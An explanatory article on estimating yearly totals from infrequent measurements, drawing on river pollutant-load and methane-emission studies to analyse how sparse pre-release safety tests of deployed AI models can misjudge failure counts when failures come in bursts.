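# Estimating time-varying risk from infrequent snapshot evaluations

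## What does a snapshot evaluation measure, and what total is wanted from it?

A snapshot evaluation measures a system at one moment, or over a period short enough to treat as one. A technician makes a snapshot evaluation of a river by collecting a bottle of water for laboratory analysis. An AI developer makes one of a language model by running safety tests shortly before release. The decision that follows usually depends on a total over a longer period, such as how much phosphorus the river carried into a lake this year or how many serious failures the model will produce before its next test.

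Estimating time-varying risk from infrequent snapshots means using a few readings to estimate a total over months, when the quantity changes between readings. Hydrologists have worked on this problem for decades, and engineers who measure methane leaks from oil and gas sites face it too. Unlike AI safety researchers, they can sometimes check an estimate from sparse readings against the true total, because someone has measured continuously for the whole period.

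### Rate, total and sampling interval

Write r(t) for the rate, meaning the amount of the quantity per unit of time at moment t. The total over a period that runs from 0 to T is the rate added up over every moment in it:

R = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

On a graph of the rate against time, the total is the area under the curve. If the rate is constant, the total is the rate multiplied by the duration, so a leak of 3 kilograms an hour releases 72 kilograms a day. The total is harder to determine when the rate changes between measurements.

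Hydrologists call the rate the flux and the total the load. Richards (1998), in *Estimation of Pollutant Loads in Rivers and Streams*, a guide for American water-monitoring programmes, calls the idea of a load "deceptively simple". The difficulty he has in mind is practical, since no instrument measures the flux directly. Monitoring staff calculate it by multiplying the concentration of the pollutant by the flow of the water. Flow is much cheaper to measure, because an automatic gauge records the height of the river every hour or quarter of an hour, and a known relationship converts height into flow. Measuring concentration usually requires a laboratory and costs from a few dollars to more than a thousand dollars a sample. Staff may therefore know the flow on every day of the year but the concentration on only 25 of them.

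The integral therefore becomes a sum. *Pollutant Load Estimation for Water Quality Monitoring Projects* (2013), a technical note for the US Environmental Protection Agency, calculates it by multiplying each measured concentration by the flow and by the length of time the measurement represents, then adding the products. The sampling interval is the time between one snapshot and the next. The interpolation rule is the assumption used to fill in the rate across that interval, such as assuming that the last reading held until the next one.

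Snapshots vary in how long they last. The Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council (ITRC), a coalition of American environmental regulators, counts a single infrared picture of a gas leak as instantaneous, while some mobile methane surveys collect data for at least 15 minutes at a site before calculating a rate. Even 15 minutes is a tiny fraction of the year when the goal is an annual total.

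### Two sources of error, and two ways of being wrong

An estimated total can be wrong because of measurement error, where the readings are wrong, or sampling error, where most moments went unmeasured. Sampling error remains even when every reading is exact.

Sediment data from the Sandusky River in Ohio illustrate sampling error. Richards took a year of daily data and kept one day a month. The monthly series happened to include the peaks of two of the year's four major storms. He notes that if the dates had fallen about ten days later, the series would have included practically no storm observations and the load estimate would have been far too low. This could happen even with perfect laboratory work. A sensor that sits in the river and slowly grows a coat of algae illustrates measurement error. It can take readings as often as needed, so there is hardly any sampling error, but the readings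 drift away from the true values while still looking plausible. Only occasional water samples tested in a laboratory will reveal the drift.

Moatar and Meybeck (2005) separate the two sources of uncertainty in the same way for river fluxes. So do Garland, Gibbs and colleagues (2022) in *Onshore oil and gas*, a report for England's Environment Agency on methane from whole sites. Garland and colleagues divide the uncertainty in an annual figure into the error made during the measuring campaign and the uncertainty about how well the campaign represents the year. Because emissions can be both sporadic and large, they infer that rough monitoring all year round may leave less uncertainty in the annual total than very accurate monitoring for a short time. This inference depends on how such sites behave and will not hold for a site that leaks steadily. Where leaks are not steady, money spent on a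 better instrument may go toward reducing the smaller of the two errors.

Over many repetitions of a method, bias is how far its estimates lie from the truth on average, and precision is how tightly they cluster. Richards illustrates bias with rivers that carry more of a substance during the working week, because that is when people produce it. A programme that samples such a river every Tuesday will estimate too high or too low, depending on where Tuesday falls in the cycle. Its readings will also agree with each other rather well, because they all come from the same point in the week, and this agreement will make them look reliable.

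A method can also have the opposite fault, poor precision without bias. In *Sampling variability under extreme skewness*, Daniels and Hammerling (2026) repeatedly drew samples of 200 from a set of 7,000 methane emission rates for the Denver-Julesburg oil and gas basin. The average of the sample means matches the true mean, so the method is unbiased, but the middle 95% of the sample means ranged from 40.5% below the true mean to 209.6% above it. These samples were taken across sites at one time, though Daniels and Hammerling argue that the lesson also applies to readings of one site through time. A real campaign gives only one such sample, so its estimate can be far from the true mean even though the average over many campaigns would be correct.

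### How risk fits the scheme

For risk, the quantity to add up is harmful events. The hazard rate, λ(t), is the instantaneous rate at which such events occur given the conditions at that moment, and for a system in use it is a product:

λ(t) = u(t) × p(t)

Here u(t) is exposure per unit of time, such as sessions per week, and p(t) is the chance of harm per use. Sessions per week times failures per session gives failures per week. Use corresponds to the river's flow and the chance of harm to its concentration, and again the first is easier to measure than the second. A developer that logs its traffic knows u(t) nearly all the time but learns about p(t) only when it tests. The hazard can also double without any change to the model if twice as many people use it.

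Integrating the hazard over a period gives H, the expected number of events. For harms that are bad in proportion to their number, H is the total to ask for. For harms where a single event would be a disaster, people more often want the chance of at least one:

P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−H)

The formula can be derived by dividing the period into tiny steps of length δ. In the standard definition of a process with a time-varying rate, as in LibreTexts' *Non-homogeneous Poisson Processes*, the chance of no event in a step is 1 − λ(t)δ, apart from negligible terms, and the steps are independent. The chance of no event in the whole period is therefore the product of these factors. For small x, 1 − x is very nearly exp(−x), so the product is very nearly exp(−Σλ(t)δ), and as the steps shrink, the sum becomes the integral H. Lecture notes from the University of Liège give the same result for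 machine failures, as the chance that the first failure comes after a given time. The formula depends only on the area under the hazard curve, so a year with one high-risk fortnight and low risk otherwise gives the same answer as a year of constant moderate risk if the areas are equal.

H, the expected number of harmful outputs, is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives 1 million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They write that this makes one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − exp(−1), about 63%. In a footnote, they treat the two as approximately equal, which is accurate when H is small (at H = 0.01 the probability is 0.00995) but not when H is around 1, as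 it is here.

Risk can also be totaled over uses instead of time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define aggregate risk as one minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries in a deployment. When each p is small, this is approximately the exponential formula, with the sum of the p's as H.

The formula holds when events are independent of one another given the hazard. If the expected number of failures in a year is 2 and they arrive independently, the chance of at least one is 86%. If they instead arrive ten at a time, because somebody posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) on a forum and others copy it, the same 2 expected failures amount to 0.2 expected outbreaks, and the chance of at least one failure drops to 18%. Uncertainty about the hazard also lowers this chance. An evaluator who thinks H is equally likely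 to be 0 or 4 still expects 2 failures, but should average the chance of at least one failure over the two cases, which gives 49%. If the developer patches the model after the first failure, the expected count falls but the chance of at least one failure stays the same.

### Why the rate of risk is harder to read

Unlike a sediment sample, which contains the sediment being measured, a safety test doesn't contain the catastrophe, so the evaluator has to infer the hazard from something else. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains that many metrics in AI safety evaluations are proxies for the risk itself. For example, an evaluation of biological risk measures whether the model supplies relevant information, or whether people plan faster with its help in a controlled exercise. Estimating the number of attacks per year from these results also requires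 a series of judgements about who would attempt an attack and what else would stop them, which test scores don't provide.

Even where the test measures the harmful output directly, the result depends heavily on how many answers are sampled per request. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small and medium-sized models. When they took only the most predictable answer from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change its chance of producing harm by several orders of magnitude. So p(t) is an average over the mix of requests users are sending, and it changes with that mix.

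Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If the true rate is one failure per million uses, a test of 1,000 ordinary uses has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any. Passing a test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment results and real-world behaviour, and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

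Researchers can also check river estimates against a true total afterwards, but deployed models mostly lack one. A recorder can log the cloudiness of the water continuously for two years. If a user acts on a harmful answer without telling anyone, that answer may never be counted.

### A running example

In this invented example, a deployed model handles 1 million sessions a week for 52 weeks. It produces 1 serious failure per million sessions in 50 of those weeks, and 50 per million in the other two, which are consecutive. A burst is a short period like this, when the failure rate is many times its usual level.

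| | Weeks | Serious failures per week | Serious failures in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Burst | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Whole year | 52 | | 150 |

Two thirds of the failures occur in 4% of the time. The average for the year is just under 3 failures a week, but the model does not fail at that rate in any week.

With 150 expected failures, at least one is almost certain, so the count is the useful total here. The probability becomes useful for rarer and worse outcomes. If each serious failure independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, H for the catastrophe would be 0.15, and the chance of at least one in the year would be about 14%. Without the burst, that chance would be 5%.

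Transport in rivers can be more concentrated in time than this. On the River Exe in Devon, Walling, Webb and Woodward (1992), in *Some sampling considerations in the design of effective strategies*, found that about half of the suspended sediment over two years moved in 1% of the time, and 90% in roughly 5%. The concentration depends on the substance. In five tributaries of Lake Erie that Richards tabulates, between 80% and 98% of the year's suspended solids moved in the busiest 10% of the time, but for nitrate and nitrite the share was as low as 26% in one river. The example assumes, without proving it, that the failures of AI models bunch together like sediment. Whether they do, or are spread out more like nitrate, is an empirical question.

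### Three questions for one snapshot

Someone with a new test result may want to know the current level, the total since the previous test, or the total until the next one. Suppose the developer in the example tests in week 20 and correctly finds 1 failure per million sessions. The developer then knows the level in week 20. Measurement error or test sessions unlike real ones could have made the result wrong, but a better test in week 20 would fix either problem.

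If the previous test was in week 8 and the latest is in week 20, the total since the previous test includes eleven untested weeks. A more accurate reading in week 20 gives no more information about week 14. The developer has to assume how the rate behaved between the two readings, but can at least check that assumption against traffic logs and user complaints, because those weeks have already happened.

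To estimate the total until the next test, the developer has a measurement only from the start of the period. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that queries in testing and deployment come from the same distribution. They note that data from a trial release can partly correct a mismatch but doesn't handle shifts over time. The developer has to make assumptions about p(t) in later weeks, when users may have found new tricks and the model itself may have changed, and about u(t), because the traffic for those weeks is still a forecast.

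## How are sparse readings turned into a total?

Some interpolation rules fill the gaps between readings using only the readings. Others also use a quantity that is easier to measure and was recorded throughout the period, such as a river's flow or a deployed model's traffic.

### Rules that need only the readings

Suppose that tests at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ gave the rates r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. The simplest rule carries each reading forward until the next one:

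R̂ = Σ rᵢ × (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

The hat marks an estimate. This rule assumes that the rate changes only when somebody measures it. That is unrealistic, but the rule can be applied without a later reading. A developer who assumes, until the next test, that a model is as safe as its latest test showed is implicitly carrying the reading forward.

Joining the readings with straight lines gives

R̂ = Σ ½ (rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁) × (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

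and assumes that the rate moved steadily from each reading to the next. The total is the same as if each reading had held for half of the interval on either side of it. Because the rule needs a reading at both ends of an interval, it can cover the weeks between two past tests but not the weeks since the latest one.

Analysts can also ignore the order of the readings and multiply their average by the length of the period:

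R̂ = T × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

This assumes that the readings were taken at times typical of the whole period. If the readings are evenly spaced and start at the beginning of the period, the result is the same as carrying each one forward.

### What one jump does to the estimate

Take an interval of length h between two exact readings. The rate is r at the start, jumps by D after a time τ (tau), and stays at r + D until the next reading. The true total for the interval is

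rτ + (r + D)(h − τ) = rh + D(h − τ)

Carrying the first reading forward gives a total of rh, which leaves out D(h − τ). If the jump is equally likely at any moment between the readings, τ averages h/2, so the rule leaves out Dh/2 on average. The error is close to zero when the jump comes just before the second reading and close to Dh when it comes just after the first.

The straight line gives a total of rh + Dh/2. Subtracting the true total leaves an error of D(τ − h/2), which is zero on average but can be as large as Dh/2 in either direction.

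Suppose a model's serious failures jump from 1 a week to 5 a week between two tests 12 weeks apart. Carrying the first result forward gives a total of 12 failures, and drawing a straight line between the two results gives 36. If the jump came after 3 weeks, the true total is 48, and if it came after 9 weeks, the true total is 24. The straight-line estimate is 12 too low in the first case and 12 too high in the second, while carrying forward is too low by 36 and by 12. If the jump is equally likely to come at any time between the tests, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is Dh/√3 for carrying forward and half that, Dh/√12, for the straight line, where D is the size of the jump and h is the time between tests.

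The gap widens when the jumps mostly go the same way, as they might if users keep finding new jailbreaks. After four upward jumps of this size at independent random moments, carrying forward underestimates the total by 96 failures on average. The straight line's errors partly cancel, so the root-mean-square error in its total is about 28 failures. After a downward jump, such as one caused by a successful patch, carrying forward overestimates instead.

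More frequent testing also helps less with jumps than with smooth change. The straight-line method is called the trapezoidal rule, and for a smooth curve its error over a period T is at most T × h² × M / 12, where M is the largest absolute value of the rate's second derivative, a measure of how sharply the curve bends. Halving h cuts that limit to a quarter, but it only halves the limit for a jump, which is Dh/2. The table compares the two over 48 weeks, using a smooth rise from 1 to 5 failures a week (the rate at week t is 1 + 4(t/48)², for a total of 112 failures) and a single jump from 1 to 5 at a random moment.

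| Change in the rate | Rule | Error, tests every 12 weeks | Error, tests every 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | Carry forward | 22 too low | 11.5 too low |
| Smooth rise | Straight lines | 2 too high | 0.5 too high |
| One jump | Carry forward | 24 too low on average | 12 too low on average |
| One jump | Straight lines | 0 on average, up to 24 either way | 0 on average, up to 12 either way |

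All of this assumes that the new rate lasts until the next test. Both rules miss a burst that starts and ends between two tests, because it affects neither reading.

### Rules that use a continuous record

Suppose a river's flow is recorded every day but its concentration is measured only on some days. One option is to interpolate linearly between the measured concentrations, instead of between the loads, and multiply each day's estimated concentration by that day's flow. A flood then raises the estimated load even if nobody sampled it.

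Another option is to multiply the average sampled concentration by V, the total volume of water in the period. This works if concentration has nothing to do with flow. If the river is dirtier when it runs high, a plain average gives too little weight to the days that carry most of the water. Ratio estimators correct for this by weighting each sample by its flow:

R̂ = V × (Σ cᵢqᵢ) / (Σ qᵢ)

The fraction is the load on the sampled days divided by the water on those days, and the rule assumes the same ratio held for the rest of the period. For a deployed model, the equivalent would be to multiply the number of sessions in the year by the failures per session in the tested weeks.

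With few samples the ratio has a small bias of its own, because it divides one chance quantity by another. Beale's estimator, from 1962, corrects for this. Writing r for the load cq on a sampled day, and r̄ and q̄ for the averages over n samples, it is

R̂ = V × (r̄ / q̄) × [1 + cov(r, q) / (n r̄ q̄)] / [1 + var(q) / (n q̄²)]

when the samples are a small fraction of all possible moments. If load is exactly proportional to flow, the two brackets are equal and nothing changes. If concentration rises with flow, the upper bracket is larger and the estimate goes up. Suppose there are 12 samples, the variance of the flow equals the square of its mean, and the covariance is 1.5 times the product of the two means. The correction is then 1.125 / 1.083, an increase of just under 4%.

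### Rating curves and Ferguson's correction

A rating curve predicts a concentration for every unsampled day from that day's flow. Analysts take the sampled days, plot the logarithm of concentration against the logarithm of flow, and fit a straight line:

log c = log a + b log q

A straight line between the logarithms of concentration (c) and flow (q) is equivalent to the curve c = a × qᵇ. Hydrologists use the curve to predict a concentration for every recorded flow, multiply each prediction by its flow, and add up the results. If b is positive, concentration rises with flow, as it usually does for sediment. Concentration falls when b is negative, because rain dilutes the substance. The method assumes that the same line holds in every season and at flows higher than any sampled, which often include the largest floods.

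Converting back from logarithms makes the total too low. Suppose a river has the same flow on two days, with 10 milligrams of sediment per litre on one and 1,000 on the other. The average is 505. In base-10 logarithms the values are 1 and 3, their average is 2, and converting back gives 100. A line fitted to logarithms predicts this lower, typical concentration, but a total depends on the average.

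In 1986 the hydrologist R. I. Ferguson proposed a correction. Each real concentration is the curve's prediction multiplied by exp(ε), where ε is the scatter of the natural logarithm around the line. Converting back from logarithms raises high values more than it lowers low ones. For example, exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(−1) is 0.37, which average 1.54 instead of 1. If ε is normally distributed with variance s², the average of exp(ε) is exp(s²/2), so the analyst multiplies the estimated load by exp(s²/2). *Suspended-Sediment Database*, a US government text, lists this as the quasi-maximum likelihood estimator. The correction adds 13% to the load when s is 0.5 and 65% when s is 1. An alternative called smearing does not assume a normal distribution and multiplies by the average of exp(ε) over the actual samples.

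Both corrections address only the bias from taking logarithms. *Unbiased Estimates and Confidence Intervals of Riverine Loads* (Tada and Tanakamaru, 2022) points out that they can't correct a bias caused by the choice of sampling days. For example, Walling and colleagues fitted rating curves for the River Exe to 50 simulated programmes of weekly sampling, and to another 50 that added 70 flood samples each. The uncorrected curves could fall far short of the true sediment load, especially with weekly samples alone. Ferguson's correction and a non-parametric one improved the estimates somewhat, but Walling and colleagues concluded that they did not fix the problem as fully as Ferguson had implied.

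A regression can also use records other than flow. On the Little Bear River in Utah, Jones, Horsburgh and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Sampling Frequency on Estimation of Annual Total Phosphorus*, used the water's cloudiness, which a sensor measured every half hour. At one site they estimated suspended solids in milligrams per litre as 3.58 plus 1.31 times the sensor reading. This equation uses no logarithms, so it needs no correction for them. For a deployed model, some signal in its logs might be used in the same way.

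### Testing the rules on dense records

To check a rule, researchers compute the true load from a full, dense record, then apply the rule to a few of the readings. They repeat this with many sets of dates, because the dates can affect the estimate as much as they did on the Sandusky River.

The Loire at Orléans has near-daily measurements from 1981 to 1985. In *Compared performances of different algorithms for estimating annual nutrient loads*, Moatar and Meybeck (2005) filled the gaps to make a daily record and simulated 100 monthly sampling programmes for each year. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the error for five of their seven rules, as percentages of the true annual load. Orthophosphate is a dissolved form of phosphorus, and particulate phosphorus travels in or on particles.

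| Rule | Nitrate | Orthophosphate | Total phosphorus | Particulate phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average load × duration | +2 ± 19 | +3 ± 23 | 0 ± 20 | −4 ± 24 |
| Each concentration held for an interval | −15 ± 9 | −17 ± 12 | −17 ± 9 | −16 ± 18 |
| Average concentration × total flow | −22 ± 9 | −16 ± 9 | −5 ± 7 | +2 ± 13 |
| Flow-weighted ratio | 0 ± 7 | +1 ± 13 | −2 ± 10 | −5 ± 17 |
| Straight lines between concentrations | 0 ± 6 | 0 ± 13 | −2 ± 8 | −5 ± 16 |

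Multiplying the average sampled load by the duration had little bias, but its errors varied widely because it uses the flow on only the 12 sampled days. When flow on those days was more than 1.2 times the year's average, the estimate could be 60% too high.

Straight-line interpolation and the flow-weighted ratio did best for nitrate and orthophosphate. Nitrate in the Loire follows the seasons, almost disappearing in August and peaking in December and January, so monthly samples track it well. Multiplying the average concentration by the total flow gave a nitrate load 22% too low, probably because the average counts an August sample as heavily as a January one, although much more water flows in January. That same method did best for particulate phosphorus, which has no simple relationship with flow, so weighting by flow mainly lets a few high-flow samples dominate the estimate. The straight-line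 results may look slightly better than they should, since Moatar and Meybeck also used straight lines to fill gaps in the record they tested the estimates against.

They also tried a rating curve for nitrate, with separate lines for summer and winter. Its estimates had a standard deviation of only 4%, but they were 30% too high in 1984 and 8% too low in 1985. The lines were based on samples pooled over four years, so they probably could not fit a year that differed from the others.

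The flow-weighted ratio also performed best in Brittany, where Birgand, Faucheux and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainties in assessing annual nitrate loads and concentration indicators*, tested eight rules on 50 watershed-years of hourly to daily nitrate data from nine small watersheds. Its bias was under 3% in most watersheds, even with two months between samples. Adding a Beale-type correction did not improve it. Straight-line interpolation, which had worked very well for nitrate on the Loire, was badly biased. In most of these watersheds, rain dilutes the nitrate, so its concentration falls sharply when the flow peaks. A straight line between two ordinary days misses this dip, which is a likely reason for the bias.

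Birgand and colleagues also found that the bias of the load estimates grew almost in proportion to the sampling interval. On the Loire, the spread of the 1981 estimates shrank roughly in proportion to the interval. Both results seem closer to what we would expect from a quantity that jumps than from one that changes smoothly, though neither study isolated the cause.

*Influence of sampling frequency and load calculation methods* (2018) compares five rules on the Manawatu River in New Zealand, using daily measurements from May 2010 to April 2011. With monthly samples, the rating curve had the smallest root-mean-square error for total nitrogen, total phosphorus and suspended solids, but it greatly overestimated the load of nitrate, which floods dilute. A ratio estimator was again no real improvement on flow-weighting. A flow-stratified rule, which treats samples from different ranges of flow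 separately, had slightly smaller errors than either for phosphorus, total nitrogen and suspended solids, but more bias. Sampling fortnightly instead of monthly did not significantly improve the estimates for nitrate, total nitrogen or dissolved phosphorus. Sampling every week or every two days did improve them for total phosphorus and suspended solids.

Errors on the Exe were much larger for substances that move with particles. Walling and colleagues thinned two years of continuous sediment data to one sample every 7, 14 or 28 days and applied two rules, average load times duration and the flow-weighted ratio. Estimates ranged from less than 10% to 300% of the true load. Sampling every 28 days gives only 26 samples in two years, and they could all miss the floods.

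Phosphorus in small catchments can be almost as hard to estimate. Cassidy and Jordan (2011), in *Limitations of instantaneous water quality sampling in surface-water catchments*, had several measurements a day and concluded that only near-continuous monitoring was adequate, though they add that this may apply mainly to small streams that rise and fall quickly. Worrall, Howden and Burt report in *Assessment of sample frequency bias and precision in fluvial flux calculations* that Cassidy and Jordan's weekly samples underestimated loads by up to 60%.

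The same two researchers tested a cheaper compromise, an automatic sampler that fills one of its 24 bottles every 7 hours. A full set takes a week and covers each hour of the day once. In Jordan and Cassidy (2011), *Assessing a 24/7 solution for monitoring water quality loads*, the middle half of the estimates lay between 96% and 110% of the true phosphorus load in one year and between 97% and 104% in the next. Another approach is to mix many small samples in one container, which averages them. Cassidy, Jordan and colleagues (2018), in *Assessments of Composite and Discrete Sampling Approaches for Water Quality Monitoring*, found that mixed samples gave more stable but less accurate estimates than the 24 separate bottles.

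The flow-weighted ratio performed poorly in one test, despite its good record. Worrall and colleagues used three years of hourly data on dissolved organic carbon in the River Dee at Chester. With monthly samples, the usual rules, including the flow-weighted ratio, gave 40–45% of the true load. Multiplying average concentration by total flow gave 92% when the average came from a statistical distribution fitted to all three years of samples. Applying their method to Great Britain raised the estimated national load of dissolved organic carbon by 97%.

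The Dee result is hard to reconcile with the formulas. Both rules multiply total flow by an average of the sampled concentrations, so for the flow-weighted rule to give 45% of the true load and the plain rule 92%, the flow-weighted average would have to be about half the plain average. That would require much lower carbon concentrations at high flow, which would also lower the true load. Until somebody repeats the result on another river, it's weak evidence for preferring the plain average.

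### Why no rule wins everywhere

Tada and Tanakamaru argue that testing rules on one river after another can't identify a generally reliable rule, because a rule that does well with one substance and sampling plan may fail with another. They instead divide each sampled day's load by the chance that day had of being sampled, then add the results, which gives an unbiased estimate of the total for any river. If 12 days out of 365 are chosen at random, each sampled day counts 365/12 times, or about 30, which is the same as multiplying average load by duration. If the chance of sampling a day is proportional to its flow, the same calculation becomes average concentration times total flow. The same rule can therefore be unbiased under one sampling plan and biased under another, even on the same river.

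The argument is sound, but it only concerns bias, and precision also matters when an agency has a single estimate of the year's load. On the Loire, multiplying the average load by the duration gave almost no bias for total phosphorus, with a standard deviation of 20%. Drawing straight lines between readings gave estimates that were 2% too low, with a standard deviation of 8%, so in a single year they would usually be closer to the true load.

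The error also depends on the type of river. In *Uncertainties in annual riverine phosphorus load estimation*, Johnes thinned daily phosphorus records from 17 British catchments, totalling 39 years of data. Errors were smaller where groundwater supplied much of the flow and few people lived in the catchment. Catchment size made no clear difference.

More elaborate regressions may do better where records are long. Snelder, McDowell and Fraser (2024) compared three rules on 20 years of daily flows and monthly samples from 77 New Zealand rivers in *Estimation of nutrient loads from monthly water quality data*. They preferred a seven-term regression that accounts for flow, season and long-term trend, because its load estimates were more realistic and more precise. But they had only monthly concentrations, so they could not check the estimates against a true total.

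### The busiest 2% of the time

Michel Meybeck and Florentina Moatar measure how unevenly a load arrives by the share of the total that the river carries on the busiest 2% of days. These are the days with the highest loads, and they add up to about a week in each year. If the load were the same every day, the share would be 2%. For suspended solids, Moatar and Meybeck cite values from 6.3% on the Mississippi to more than 90% on the Walla Walla River in the north-western United States. In the running example of a deployed model, the busiest 2% of the year falls inside the burst and contains about 35% of the serious failures.

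A high index means that a few days decide the total and that sparse sampling will probably miss them, so errors should grow with it. On the Loire they mostly did:

| Substance | Share of load in busiest 2% of the time | Error at 95% confidence, monthly samples | Interval needed for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | 11% | ±13% | 15 days |
| Orthophosphate | 12% | ±26% | 10 days |
| Total phosphorus | 13.7% | ±20% | 10 days |
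| Particulate phosphorus | 16.8% | ±34% | 5 days |

Orthophosphate does not follow the order, and four substances at one site are too few to test the relationship properly. The required intervals also come from a single wet year, 1981.

Calculating the index for a load requires a dense record, which most monitoring programmes lack. In the second part of *Uncertainties in assessing annual nitrate loads and concentration indicators*, Birgand, Faucheux and colleagues (2011) instead calculated it for the water alone, which gauges record continuously. Across the same 50 watershed-years, the share of the year's water that flowed during the 2% of the time with the highest flow predicted the error in the nitrate load well (r² above 0.75 at every sampling interval). They used this relationship to make charts for choosing a sampling interval. To keep the error within ±10%, a watershed with an index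 of 10% needs monthly samples, and one with an index of 25% needs them at least weekly.

With monthly samples, the charts imply errors between ±6% and ±14%. In the first part of the study, errors ranged from ±5% to ±35%, and results were much less precise in two artificially drained watersheds, where flow was more concentrated in time. The charts apply only where nitrate responds to flow as it did in the watersheds used to make them.

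The shortcut works because floods increase both the flow of water and the amount of material it carries. But in the running example, traffic is constant, so an index calculated from sessions would be 2%, the lowest possible value, and would give no warning of the burst.

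## What errors follow when most of the total comes in short bursts?

Suppose the developer in the running example tests the model four times a year, 13 weeks apart, and every test gives the true failure rate at that moment. The first test is equally likely to come at any time in the first 13 weeks. The year still has 150 serious failures, 100 of them in a single two-week burst.

For 2 out of every 13 start dates, one of the four tests falls inside the burst. The readings are then 1, 1, 1 and 50 failures a week. Each is applied to 13 weeks, so the estimate is 13 × 53 = 689 failures. For the other 11 start dates, every test shows 1 failure a week and the estimate is 52 failures.

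| Result of the four tests | Probability | Estimate for the year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All miss the burst | 11/13 (85%) | 52 | 65% too low |
| One falls in the burst | 2/13 (15%) | 689 | 359% too high |

The average estimate over all start dates is (11/13 × 52) + (2/13 × 689) = 44 + 106 = 150, which is the true total. The method is therefore unbiased, but no single estimate is close to 150. Most developers would get 52, about a third of the true total, and a few would get 689, more than four times the true total. The root-mean-square error is 230 failures, which is larger than the year's total.

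A developer cannot detect this from the readings alone. If four tests all show 1 failure a week, the standard error calculated from their spread is zero. Several years of testing may not help. If every year had one such burst at a random time, there would be a 51% chance that the 16 quarterly tests in four years missed all four bursts. A developer who then got a reading of 50 after 16 readings of 1 might discard it as a faulty test. That would make an unbiased method biased, because the rare high estimates balance the many low ones.

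The error also affects the estimated chance of at least one catastrophe in the year. The true chance was 14% if one serious failure in a thousand causes a catastrophe, but a developer who estimates 52 failures would get 5%, and one who estimates 689 would get 50%. Across all start dates, the estimates average 12%, below the true 14%, because 1 − exp(−H) rises more slowly as H grows. An unbiased estimate of the expected count therefore gives a probability that is too low on average.

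Testing every four weeks raises the chance that a test falls in the burst to one half. The estimate is 248 if one does and 52 if none does. With tests every two weeks, exactly one always falls in the burst, so the estimate is 150 whatever the start date.

### The length and number of the bursts

The same reasoning works for any burst. Let d be its length, h the time between tests, and a the amount by which the rate rises above its usual level. If d is shorter than h, the chance that a test falls in the burst is d/h. If a test does fall in the burst, the estimate counts the burst as lasting the whole interval, which adds ah to the total. If no test does, the burst adds nothing to the estimate.

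On average the estimate adds ah × d/h = ad, which is what the burst really contributed. The average of the square is (ah)² × d/h = a²hd, so the variance is

a²hd − a²d² = a²d² × (h/d − 1)

Taking the square root and dividing by the true contribution, ad, gives a relative standard deviation of √(h/d − 1). With N equal bursts at independent times and nothing between them, the variance and the true total are both N times as large, so

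relative standard deviation = √((h/d − 1) / N)

The table applies this to tests 13 weeks apart.

| Length of each burst | 1 burst | 10 bursts | 100 bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 949% | 300% | 95% |
| 1 week | 346% | 110% | 35% |
| 2 weeks | 235% | 74% | 23% |

If the rate between bursts is steady but above zero, the result has to be multiplied by the share of the total that the bursts add. In the running example, the burst adds 98 failures to the 52 that would have happened anyway, so the share is 98/150, and 235% becomes 153%. Applied to the total of 150 failures, that gives the error of 230 failures calculated above.

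For bursts much shorter than the interval between tests, the error is proportional to the square root of the interval, so testing twice as often cuts it by only about 30%, less than for a lasting jump or a smooth change. The error falls much faster once the interval is close to the length of the burst. If a burst lasts two and a half intervals, two or three tests fall in it, and the estimate of its contribution is 20% too low or too high.

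The errors are lopsided, which a standard deviation doesn't show. With ten two-week bursts and quarterly tests, there is a 19% chance that no test falls in a burst, which makes the estimate zero. There is a 34% chance that exactly one test falls in a burst, which makes the estimate 35% too low. So more than half of estimates are at least 35% too low, and some of the rest are several times too high. Daniels and Hammerling's methane samples were skewed in the same way, with a long tail of estimates far above the true mean.

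### Pooling many sites or systems

Readings from many systems can make up for having few readings of each. If 100 systems each have one two-week burst at its own random time, the error falls from 235% for a single system to 23% for their combined total (leaving out the steady background). This can help an agency that wants a figure for a whole region or industry, but it doesn't improve the estimate for an operator with only one system.

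The benefit depends on the bursts being independent. If one cause produces all 100 bursts in the same fortnight, and all the tests take place on the same day, either every test falls in a burst or none does. The error for 100 systems is then 235%, the same as for one. This could happen to a hundred customer services built on the same language model if somebody published a jailbreak for that model.

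Partial dependence is nearly as harmful. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two systems, pooling n of them multiplies the relative standard deviation by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between systems, pooling 100 systems reduces the error from 235% to 107%. Pooling 1,000 reduces it only to 105%, because pooling can't reduce the error below √ρ times the error for a single system.

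Spreading out the test dates can restore the benefit even if the bursts coincide. If the tests of the 100 systems are spaced evenly over the 13 weeks, 15 or 16 of them always fall in the shared burst, and the estimate of what the burst added is within about 4%. The tests need to fall in or out of bursts independently of one another or, better still, be evenly spread.

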